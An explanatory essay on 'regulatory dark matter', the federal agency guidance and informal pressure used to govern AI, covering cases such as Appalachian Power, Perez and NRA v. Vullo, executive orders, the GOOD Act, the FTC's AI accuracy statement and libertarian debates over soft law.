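# Regulatory dark matter and governing AI through agency guidance

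## What regulatory dark matter is and how it differs from a rule

Regulatory dark matter is a term for the memoranda, guidance documents, bulletins, notices and informal pressure that US federal agencies use to shape what people and companies do without issuing a regulation. Clyde Wayne Crews, a policy analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank, coined it in 2015. Crews and others who use the term argue that agencies are making law while avoiding the procedure Congress set for it. The dispute extends to artificial intelligence because the federal government has approached AI largely through such documents and promises. In CEI's *Time to shine more light on regulators’ ‘shadow boxes’*, Crews includes the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among his examples.

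### From statute to informal pressure

Statutes rank above agency rules and guidance, and only Congress can pass them. They are often broad. In 1990, for example, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require operating permits for power plants and factories, and it left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write regulations on what a permit program must contain.

Regulations of that kind are legislative rules. They have the force of law, so a company that violates one is in much the same position as if it had violated the statute. Because these rules are binding, the agency normally has to issue them through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets this procedure for agencies generally, and some statutes, such as the Clean Air Act, have their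 own version.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment. An interpretive rule tells the public how an agency reads a statute or regulation, and a policy statement tells the public how the agency plans to use powers it already has. Most guidance documents are one or the other, whether the agency labels them circulars, bulletins, letters or FAQs, and an agency can post one on its website without first seeking public comment. The drawback for the agency, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in the Supreme Court's 2015 opinion in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*, is that interpretive rules lack the force of law, and judges do not give them that weight when deciding cases. An agency that takes a company to court must therefore show that the company violated the statute or a legislative rule, not just that it ignored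 the guidance.

Informal pressure, which lawyers also call jawboning, is a step less formal than guidance. It consists of requests, warnings or threats from officials who rely on powers they hold but have not formally used. Often there is no document, and the company under pressure has no proposal to comment on beforehand and may have no record to show a judge afterwards. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *What Is Regulatory Dark Matter?* gives the example of Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department effort that the institute describes as an intimidation campaign against legal but disfavored businesses, such as pawn shops, and their banks.

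### When a court treats guidance as a rule

An agency could exploit the exemption by writing a rule and calling it guidance. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, decided the best-known case on this point. EPA's 1992 permit rule required states to add "periodic monitoring" to a permit where the underlying emission standard did not call for regular testing. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a nineteen-page guidance document that required state officials to judge whether existing monitoring was good enough, even where a standard already called for regular tests, and to demand more where it was not. Power companies and trade groups for the chemical and oil industries sued. EPA replied that the document bound nobody, citing the disclaimer in its last paragraph.

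Writing for the court in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Randolph (2000) rejected that defense. The judge held that guidance can be "for all practical purposes" binding, depending on how the agency behaves. The relevant signs are whether the agency treats the document as controlling in the field, handles it the way it handles a legislative rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply. Randolph did not say whether one of these is enough.

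The facts weakened EPA's case. The agency admitted that its position on the disputed point was settled, and it had the power to block state permits it objected to. State officials who had the guidance were already insisting on continuous smoke monitors where the standard required only that a trained observer look at the plume. Randolph dismissed the disclaimer as "boilerplate" that EPA had put at the end of all its guidance since 1991.

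This established only that the court could review the document. To decide whether it was lawful, Randolph compared it with the 1992 rule and found that EPA had widened the rule. Moving a company from a yearly smokestack test to a monthly one changes what the company must do, and the industry said a single test could cost tens of thousands of dollars. EPA could make that kind of change only through rulemaking, so the court rejected the wider reading.

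An agency can't easily evade a test based on its conduct by calling a document guidance. But a court can apply that test only if someone sues and has evidence of what the agency did. In *Appalachian Power*, the companies had the support of trade associations, and the permit system produced written records. Where an agency has no formal veto and firms comply quietly, the question may never reach a court.

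*Perez* concerned a different question, whether an agency must use notice and comment to change its interpretation of a rule. As the Supreme Court recounted, the Department of Labor said in letters of 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. It issued new regulations in 2004, decided in 2006 that loan officers were exempt under them, and reversed itself again in 2010 without notice and comment. The Mortgage Bankers Association objected, relying on a D.C. Circuit doctrine, named after the 1997 case *Paralyzed Veterans*, that required notice and comment before an agency significantly revised an interpretive rule. The justices rejected the doctrine 9-0. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, they held that it imposed a duty on agencies beyond the maximum in the Administrative Procedure Act.

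Randolph had also cited *Paralyzed Veterans*, but for the separate point that an agency cannot turn a substantive addition into an interpretation by calling it one. *Perez* did not change that point, so courts can still strike down a substantive rule that an agency has labeled an interpretation. But an agency may reverse a true interpretation as freely as it issued it, which gives little protection to companies that want stable expectations.

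The Supreme Court also limited judicial deference to agency interpretations in 2024, when it overruled *Chevron* (1984) in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (Burba and Mathur, *DOJ’s Shifting View of Guidance Documents*, 2025). Under *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's reasoning may still persuade them. This change probably matters less for guidance than for legislative rules, because interpretive rules never had the force of law. It is also much more useful to a company willing to litigate than to one that needs the agency's goodwill while it waits for a permit.

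### What Crews counts

The phrase "regulatory dark matter" appears in the title of a July 2015 CEI blog post. That December, Crews published a first inventory, *Mapping Washington's Lawlessness 2016*, which explains the metaphor. Astrophysicists have concluded that visible matter is a tiny fraction of the universe and that most of the rest cannot be observed directly. Crews thought federal regulation was similar, with published rules as the visible part. Ballotpedia's *Regulatory dark matter* entry quotes a definition of the term that covers agency and executive-branch documents "with practical if not always technically legally binding regulatory effect".

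That is close to Randolph's "for all practical purposes", and Crews often quotes the part of the opinion where Randolph describes one guidance document yielding another until "law is made, without notice and comment". But a court asks for proof of practical effect one document at a time, while Crews counts whole classes of documents without checking how an agency used each one.

The examples also differ in whether they add or remove burdens. Some plausibly add one, such as a Labor Department blog post, cited by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, on when independent contractors may count as employees. Others remove one, such as the Internal Revenue Service's waivers of the Affordable Care Act's employer mandate, which the institute also lists. Those waivers freed employers from a duty Congress had imposed. Someone concerned with procedure can object to both kinds, but simply adding them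 together would not measure the total burden on business.

The largest figure cited for regulatory dark matter is a count of notices in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey of federal regulation, Crews (2026) counts 19,280 notices in 2025, down 24 percent from 2024, and 752,200 since 1994. Notices typically announce meetings and hearings or describe how an agency is organized, and Crews says that many are trivial. The total is close to useless as a measure of regulation, and it misleads when others repeat it. Fox Business' *The Federal Government’s Vegetative Universe*, which covered the first inventory, put a figure of 524,251 notices beside talk of bureaucrats who "hallucinate rules into being".

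Crews measures guidance more directly, by counting the documents agencies post on their websites. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Washington's Hidden Rulebook* (2025) reports 70,401 documents in its October 2025 inventory (the 2026 survey prints 70,410), compared with 108,023 a year earlier.

The inventory shrank by more than 37,000 documents in a year, but there is little sign of deregulation on that scale. The inventory mostly tracks what agencies choose to put on their websites. Crews traces the fall mainly to documents that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services removed from the database of its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services. The department's civil rights office went from 1,991 documents to five. The National Labor Relations Board's site, which had carried nearly 2,500 memoranda, was down, while an EPA portal that had vanished came back with 10,096 documents.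 Outright rescissions are far fewer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump executive order establishing a portal for regulatory dark matter* (2025) counts 221 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, listed in June 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rescinded 67 guidance documents that May, and its total in the inventory hardly moved.

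Documents are also an inconsistent unit, since a handbook may contain dozens of instructions while a letter may answer one company's question. Crews grants that people can easily disagree about whether a manual is one document or many, but replies that ordinary rules vary just as much and have no real unit apart from their cost. That is a fair reply, but it weakens the case for counting documents, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute itself says nobody knows what guidance costs. We therefore can't tell from a count of seventy thousand documents whether the burden is heavy or fairly light.

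The other figure that Crews relies on comes from the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, who asked 46 agencies in late 2017 and early 2018 for ten years of guidance. RESPA News reported that 38 of them produced more than 13,000 documents dating from January 2008 onward. At least 536 of those, or about 4 percent, were "significant", the White House budget office's label for guidance with large economic or policy effects. If that share is roughly right, the most important documents number in the hundreds. Both counts are minimums, because several major regulators, including the Interior Department, could not give a complete answer, FEDweek reported. Some agencies did not understand the definition of guidance, according to the House Oversight Committee's summary of *Committee Report Scrutinizes Federal Regulatory Guidance Practices* (2018).

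The same investigation also showed how much guidance had escaped existing oversight, which is more useful to know than the total. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *An Inventory of Federal Agency Guidance Documents*, agencies had sent only 328 of the 536 significant documents to the White House office that reviews regulations. They had sent only 189 of the 13,000 to Congress and its audit office under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress strike down agency rules. The institute writes as though all 13,000 should have gone, but the committee referred more carefully to "covered" guidance documents. The true shortfall in submissions to Congress is therefore smaller than it looks, by an amount nobody has worked out, though the shortfall in White House review is harder to explain.

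### Attempts at control

In 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13891, which told agencies to put their guidance on web portals and to write formal rules on how they would issue it. Thirty-two departments and agencies adopted such rules. The order made far more guidance visible. Crews had found only a few thousand documents in 2015, but could list 73,000 after the order.

President Biden revoked the order in 2021, and by Crews's tally 22 of the 32 agencies then repealed their rules. The inventory still grew to more than 100,000 entries. Crews takes this growth as proof that disclosure mandates work, but some of it came after the mandate ended, which suggests that a number of agencies kept the pages they had built.

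It is unclear whether the order is in force today. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden orders that had revoked it, and a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Presidential Directives on Federal Regulation* (2025) concluded that this "presumably revived" Executive Order 13891. Crews disagrees because the portals have not come back, and wants Trump to reissue the order. The two positions are partly compatible, since an order can be revived while the agency rules that implemented it stay repealed. In the 2026 survey, Crews still described what is left as "remnants". A separate 2025 order, which requires agencies to cut ten regulations for each new one, counts guidance as regulation, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute noted with approval.

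The Justice Department's internal policy has also gone back and forth. Attorney General Jeff Sessions prohibited "improper guidance documents" in 2017, and Merrick Garland withdrew the prohibition in 2021. Pamela Bondi reinstated it in February 2025, writing in the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025) that guidance is unlawful when it substitutes for rulemaking. Foley & Lardner's *Renewed Prohibition on Use of Sub-Regulatory Guidance* (2025) traces these changes because they affect fraud cases against government contractors. Bondi's memorandum is itself guidance. A footnote disclaims any enforceable rights, and a later attorney general can withdraw the memorandum quickly.

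Only a statute would outlast a change of president. The Guidance Out of Darkness (GOOD) Act would require agencies to publish their guidance in a single online location. A House committee approved a version in 2018 (House Oversight Committee, *Guidance Out of Darkness Act*, 2018), and the full House passed one in the last Congress, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed the current bill by voice vote on March 3, 2025. Its sponsors are the Republican James Comer and the Democrat Ro Khanna (Davidson, *House OKs bill to make guidance documents easier to find*, 2025), so support for it is not purely libertarian. On May 27, 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) and more than two dozen allied groups were still asking Senate leaders to pass it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

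The bill is modest. Marcum (2026), a former White House data official, supports it in *How The Senate Can Make the GOOD Act Great* but complains that it provides no money and does not require machine-readable formats or citations linking each document to the law it interprets. Crews's main complaint is that the public gets no chance to comment before an agency acts, and publishing guidance would not change that. The Competitive Enterprise Institute would go much further and treat future guidance as void unless the agency had submitted it to Congress.

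A companion proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Guidance Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), came out of committee in November 2025. It would require agencies to state on certain guidance that the document lacks the force of law. EPA's 1998 guidance ended with a similar statement, but it did not help the agency in court.

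## The case against governing AI through guidance

A disclaimer or a central website would not satisfy the libertarian critics of federal AI policy, who object that Congress never approved it and that the people it affects had no chance to comment and often no way to sue. They doubt that a company can refuse a request from an agency with other powers over it. They also think that closed dealings with officials favor large companies, and that a new president can cancel whatever a predecessor created by memo or use it for other purposes. Most of their examples come from the Biden administration, though they have since made many of the same points against President Trump.

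### The Biden administration's AI documents

In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which it called non-binding. The Blueprint set out five principles for automated systems, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. Two agencies issued guidance on laws they already enforced. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission explained how employers could check whether hiring software rejected one group far more often than another. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned employers that the Fair Credit Reporting Act could cover the algorithmic scores they bought to assess workers. None of these documents went through notice-and-comment rulemaking.

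The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was only partly guidance. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require reports to the Commerce Department from developers of the most powerful models. The reports had to cover their training plans, who held the finished model, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make it do harm. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order also told Commerce to propose regulations under an emergency-powers statute requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The objection that Congress never meant either statute for AI is about stretching a statute and has little to do with guidance.

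Other parts of the order fit the critics' description much better. The order told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps to mandate those guidelines "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Regulation would normally have required notice and comment, but "other appropriate action" might not have.

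The order handled synthetic DNA similarly. It called for a framework to "encourage" suppliers to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy from suppliers that followed it. A supplier could legally ignore the framework, but it would lose the customers who had grants from those agencies.

Little of this survived 2025. Trump revoked the order on January 20, his first day back in office. The employment commission took its document off its website that month, and the consumer bureau rescinded its warning about worker scores in May. The Blueprint, which had no legal force to withdraw, disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed.

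### Authority, comment and review

Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier models, so agencies that want to shape them must work from older statutes or from none. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026) attacks an industrial-policy plan that OpenAI published in April, and predicts that the plan's proposed governance bodies would "operate without clear legislative authorization". In the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), David McGarry made a similar point about Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which created a voluntary federal review of certain frontier models before release. The order left much to the agencies' discretion, as Biden's AI policy had, and McGarry called Congress "the missing character in this drama".

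This objection is persuasive against a document that creates a new expectation, such as the Blueprint, but weaker against one that explains existing law. An employer who uses software to reject applicants because of their race violates the Civil Rights Act even if no agency has written about algorithms. Crews accepts this premise, writing in the first part of CEI's *Misalignment by design* that fraud, negligence and coercion remain inexcusable whether or not AI is involved. If ordinary law already covers AI, an agency that explains how it applies is not obviously making new law. The explanation may still be wrong, or may widen the law as EPA's monitoring guidance did.

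The complaint about public comment does not depend on who is right about authority. TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank, made the complaint in a March 2026 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The letter, *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), cites interviews in which former officials said that public comment had improved their guidance, including one from the Federal Reserve who said "nobody is that smart". It also notes that when the antitrust agencies published draft merger guidelines in 2023, commenters complained that the draft relied on Supreme Court cases from the 1960s and 1970s, and the agencies added several recent appeals court decisions. This is modest evidence, because TechFreedom itself says the agencies added the citations to bolster their arguments, which doesn't show that they changed their policy.

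The letter has better evidence on court review. A company can usually challenge a legislative rule before the agency enforces it, but with guidance it often has to wait for an enforcement action. TechFreedom quotes a 2024 dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, who wrote that an agency "goes too far" when it announces "de facto rules" in a supposedly non-binding policy statement and so denies companies judicial review in advance. The letter also counts thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI on the FTC's website. None appears to have produced a decision on the merits from a court, the commission or its administrative law judge, probably because the cases settled. Companies trying to work out how deception law applies to AI have had to rely mostly on the agency's own opinion.

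### When a request becomes a threat

An AI company may be selling its model to one agency while a second investigates it and a third decides which countries it can export to. Officials don't need to mention these powers for the company to think of them, especially after the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026), the administration tried to compel certain outputs from Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk when it refused. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that an appeals court then upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Designations are formal acts, so they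 aren't themselves jawboning, but any company that later receives a polite request from the same government will know about them.

The First Amendment limits what officials can do informally. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unfit for young readers. The commission could not ban books, but its notices reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court rejected the commission's claim that it was only giving advice and held that this was a system of informal censorship.

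The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo had also sent guidance letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the association. The justices held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment.

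Under *Vullo*, an AI company would have to show that an official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action, and that its purpose was to punish or suppress speech. The threat can be implicit. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Officials may still criticize a company and try to persuade it.

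An AI company could often prove easily that an official had power over it. Proving what the official said may be harder, since a phone call leaves no text. The requirement that the threat concern speech could be the biggest obstacle. If an official pressures a company to change how its chatbot answers political questions, the case looks a lot like *Bantam Books*. If the official asks for a month's delay so that government experts can test whether a model can break into computer networks, the company would first have to persuade a judge that the request was aimed at expression.

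Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking. ICLE, a free-market research center, agrees. It compares training a model to the editorial choices that the Supreme Court protected in the 2024 social media case *Moody v. NetChoice*, and cites lower-court rulings that protected search results. Even if courts accept this argument, the First Amendment would protect what a model says better than a company's decision about when to release it. The constitutional limit is therefore weakest for safety testing, where federal requests to AI companies may matter most.

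### "Misalignment by design"

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Crews borrows the word for a political argument that the main danger comes from government and AI companies growing together. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in its summary of *Welcome to the Machine*, quotes him as saying that when government becomes "a partner, funder, regulator, and customer simultaneously", AI will serve political priorities.

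The second part of *Misalignment by design*, Crews's essay for CEI, argues that a government that pays for AI will want to shape it, and can do so through subsidies, procurement terms, national strategies, memoranda and guidance. Crews claims that much of this control will never appear in the Federal Register as a proposed rule, which makes it regulatory dark matter. Government also sometimes shields its contractors from liability, which weakens the private insurance, contracts and competition that Crews would rely on to contain risk. AI also makes it much cheaper to collect information about people, classify them and predict what they will do, so a government that has drawn the industry close gains a capacity for surveillance that it previously lacked. Crews writes that the greatest danger may be "government becoming more powerful through AI".

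This complaint is much broader than one about missing comment periods, and some of Crews's examples had no procedural flaw. One is the $42 billion federal broadband program, which Congress created in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Someone who objects to that program objects to industrial policy, and a public hearing would not address that objection. The wider definition also makes the term less useful, because if grants, purchases and strategies all count as dark matter, it no longer distinguishes agencies that avoid a procedure they should have followed.

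Crews also argues that subsidies, federally backed test facilities, standards boards and public-private partnerships strengthen a handful of dominant companies, while smaller ones struggle with reporting and compliance. This is plausible, because anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but only companies that officials invite can attend a private meeting, and those are likely to be large. However, Crews offers no data comparing large and small AI companies, and ordinary regulation also tends to cost small firms more for their size. The Biden order's reporting requirement, by contrast, had a computing threshold that exempted nearly everyone except the largest developers.

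Crews is less clear about whether guidance lasts. In *Welcome to the Machine* he warns that new guidance could prove "difficult or impossible to unwind", but also that a later administration could easily reshape AI policy to suit itself. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within a day of taking office. The two warnings are compatible if the documents are easy to cancel but the funding, offices and habits of cooperation persist. This has some support, since Crews notes that the Obama administration issued a national AI research plan in 2016, and that the first Trump administration and then Biden's followed with initiatives of their own. But the Biden documents that companies had to worry about most were gone within months, so in their case quick reversal is a better-documented problem than permanence.

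Crews's response to Executive Order 14409 is typical of how he applies these arguments. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he credits the administration with rejecting "formal licensing and preclearance of AI models", but objects that the order suggests a growing role for government in deciding which models count as frontier models, choosing "trusted partners" and coordinating deployment. He writes that efforts to strengthen cybersecurity are legitimate, but that policymakers should not turn voluntary collaboration into "an unofficial system of AI governance". He wrote this on the day Trump issued the order, so his warning was a prediction.

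Crews had treated Trump's AI Action Plan the same way in July 2025. In comments published by CEI, he praised its promise to cut red tape but warned that it might centralize AI oversight and funding in Washington, in a form "exploitable by tomorrow's progressives". So he criticizes Republican presidents too, even if part of his worry is about which party will hold power next.

### Guidance that the critics ask for

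In October 2025 CEI asked for more guidance when the White House science office invited comments on rules that hinder AI. In a comment signed by Alex Reinauer and Jessica Melugin, CEI said companies did not know when antitrust law would let them work together. The FTC and the Justice Department had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak said in dissent that this left business "grasping in the dark". CEI asked the agencies to consider new guidelines, starting with public hearings and a 90-day comment period before they published a draft.

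CEI's request for collaboration guidelines shows that it does not oppose guidance as such. The request suggests that CEI objects mainly to closed procedure, and its demand for hearings goes beyond what the Administrative Procedure Act requires for guidance. But the content matters to CEI as well. Collaboration guidelines set out what companies can do without being sued, so they mostly reduce risk for business. The same comment criticizes the 2023 merger guidelines, even though they went through public comment, because CEI thinks they deter useful mergers. CEI also wants to make partnerships easier, including those on AI safety and security. This is in some tension with Crews's fear of large firms cooperating behind closed doors, though the partnerships would at least be private.

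Guidance that serves a deregulatory goal is a harder test of consistency. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to curb state AI laws. It told the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) proposed such a policy statement on July 1 by a 2-0 vote. Under the proposal, a company deceives consumers if it steers a model toward ideological goals it has not disclosed, and federal law displaces a state law to the extent the two conflict. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which holds companies responsible for discriminatory outcomes.

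The statement would weaken state regulation, but it would also expose AI companies to a new federal risk. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* points out that the FTC framed the statement as guidance but extended deception law from what companies claim about their products to how they design their models. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), even businesses that adapt someone else's model could face an inquiry. A company could protect itself by disclosing its model's aims, but a disclosure buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

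Several free-market groups did apply their usual objections. TechFreedom wrote its March letter about this statement before the FTC had released a draft. The letter quoted Ferguson's own dissent to him and argued that the White House expected states to give up their laws merely because of a policy statement. The FTC later asked for comments but allowed only 24 days after publication in the Federal Register. Szóka and colleagues commended the agency for seeking comments but rejected the draft. They noted that encyclopedias have promised impartiality for a century without the FTC judging their contents, and that in 2004 the agency's chair declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced".

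Groups that share the goal of curbing state AI laws objected too. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in *Public Comment* for the libertarian Cato Institute, say agencies must not claim powers Congress has not delegated, and that "trading many regulators for one" does not help if the burden remains. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, want Congress to write the national framework, and predict that future administrations would use the FTC's new power against speech they dislike. ICLE knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both the state and the FTC Act. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group whose politics differ from those of the other groups, warns that the statement's vagueness and its origins in a presidential order create the conditions for "improper jawboning" of developers.

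These groups objected even after a comment period, so they want more than open procedure. They also want the agency to stay within the powers Congress gave it, and consultation cannot add to those powers. Their position is coherent, and they held to it when the guidance came from an administration they often agree with.

CEI's position is harder to classify. In CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*, Melugin welcomed the December order as a step toward a single federal framework, more than six months before the FTC published its draft. Crews was more guarded, writing in *Trump’s AI order* that Congress needed to reinforce the order and in *Trump’s AI plan clears the field* that firm limits on federal power "matter just as much" as overriding the states. His later essay recommends "competitive federalism", which is hard to reconcile with an urgent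 need for preemption.

The Cato comment also describes how two informal federal policies could conflict. The Trump administration had blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, and Anthropic re-released it with stronger filters that send certain questions to less capable models. Inserra and colleagues argue that this could count as deception under the FTC's draft, because the filters steer users away from the answers they asked for.

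## The case for guidance and the call for binding law

A company caught between two informal policies might prefer one binding rule, but it could wait years for one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied sixteen federal rulemakings and found that they had taken about four years on average, with the slowest taking nearly fourteen. Defenders of guidance think AI changes too quickly for such a slow process, and that guidance has merits besides speed.

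### Speed, predictability and control of staff

Legal scholars call the lag between technology and regulation the "pacing problem". Hadfield and Clark (2026) note in *Regulatory Markets* that they first posted their proposal for governing AI in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, and that OpenAI had since reached GPT-5. An agency that began an average rulemaking in December 2019 would have finished around the end of 2023, with a rule probably based on a proposal drafted before ChatGPT existed.

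An agency can issue guidance much faster than a binding rule, and it can easily correct a mistake because it can replace the guidance without notice and comment.

Before any enforcement action, guidance also tells companies how officials interpret a law. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2023 document on hiring software helped employers understand duties they already had.

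A less familiar argument for guidance is that it can limit the discretion of an agency's junior officials. An agency may employ hundreds of inspectors or reviewers, and without written instructions one might approve what another refuses. An applicant who gets the stricter reviewer can take a guidance document to a supervisor and ask why the reviewer ignored it. Guidance may still add to the influence of the senior officials who write it.

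However, guidance that is easy to correct is also less predictable. The employment commission took its document down after about twenty months, and an employer that had built its testing around it could do nothing about that. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, makes only a modest claim for soft law, the broader family of standards, codes, guidance and commitments that nobody can directly enforce. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he adapts Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others.

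### The split among libertarians

Some of the best-known advocates of soft law are libertarians. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Hagemann, Skees and Thierer argued that informal methods had already become the main way the United States governs new technology, such as driverless cars, drones and advanced medical devices. They predicted that this would continue "for better or worse" and suggested ways to limit its risks. Skees now publishes as Jennifer Huddleston.

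Hagemann's summary of the article for the American Action Forum, *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, uses the Transportation Department's guidelines on self-driving cars as its model. The department held workshops with manufacturers, researchers, state officials and advocates, and Hagemann credits the resulting guidelines with helping to avoid a patchwork of state and federal rules. For Hagemann, soft law gets its legitimacy from this kind of open, consensus-seeking process. That is a reasonable defense of a public workshop, but it doesn't cover a private call from an official, and Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, also counts "informal consultations" as soft law.

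In *Is ‘soft law’ the solution for tech policy problems?*, an op-ed in The Hill, Huddleston made the case for soft law. Crews's colleagues at the Competitive Enterprise Institute replied with *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation*, which cites Crews on regulatory dark matter and argues that the government should either enforce a restriction rigorously or leave it to voluntary groups such as trade associations. It also disputes that the pacing problem is a problem, because ride-sharing and Airbnb grew partly as a result of slow regulation, which many people consider "a feature rather than a bug".

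The two sides seem to disagree mostly about what would happen without guidance. Thierer calls soft law a "second-best" solution and says we should judge it against the alternative, which may be no governance at all. CEI is often fine with no governance, but it grants that where regulators have already caught up with a technology, free-market advocates might well prefer soft law to traditional rules. So a libertarian has good reason to side with Thierer if they expect Congress or the states to regulate AI anyway, and with Crews if they think Washington would otherwise leave AI alone.

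The first Trump administration favored soft law. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020), then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies to consider new AI rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. The memo, usually known as M-21-06, says rigid technical rules will mostly be "impractical and ineffective" because AI changes so fast. It recommends guidance, voluntary standards, and pilot programs in which agencies waive existing rules, and calls for guidance where unclear rules might hold back innovation.

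M-21-06 anticipated one of Crews's objections by warning agencies not to let private standards entrench established companies. It did less about public participation. The memo told agencies to give the public ample opportunity to take part in rulemaking, but it only encouraged them to publicize voluntary frameworks.

The guidance also did not bind the agencies themselves very well. Vought gave them until May 17, 2021 to submit their plans, but by then Biden was president. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), posted that August, is little more than a sentence in which the department reported "no information in response".

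Thierer now works at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, and still prefers soft law to licensing. In 2025 comments to the White House, R Street praised the OMB memo and asked for evolving, consensus-based standards instead of rigid rules. It also objected that the Biden administration had set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute without authorization from Congress, so R Street cares about legal authority even for a body whose work was mostly voluntary.

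The events of 2026 moved Thierer closer to Crews's position. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the government's escalating intervention against Anthropic. In September, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026)).

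Thierer and Huddleston's colleagues want Congress to act, mainly to override state AI laws. Juan Londoño, Huddleston's colleague at the Cato Institute, writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". This is not much of a change of position, because Thierer's 2020 article classed deregulation as hard law. Someone can consistently want soft law for companies and a statute that binds state legislatures.

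### Why agencies use guidance and why companies follow it

Crews suspects agencies of using guidance to get around notice and comment. Connor Raso tested that suspicion in *Strategic or Sincere?* (Yale Law Journal, 2010) by comparing the significant guidance documents that agencies had listed with the legislative rules they had issued. If agencies were evading the procedure, they should have used guidance more often when politics made rulemaking harder, for instance under divided government. Raso found little sign of this, and agencies had issued few significant guidance documents compared with rules.

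Raso's findings are decent evidence against a general habit of evasion, but they depend on agencies' own lists. The House Oversight Committee later found that many significant documents never reached White House reviewers, which suggests that agencies did not handle that category reliably. Raso's method also can't detect what agencies communicate by phone.

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, asked why companies follow documents that they are legally free to ignore. Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and advocacy groups for a 2017 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) develops the findings.

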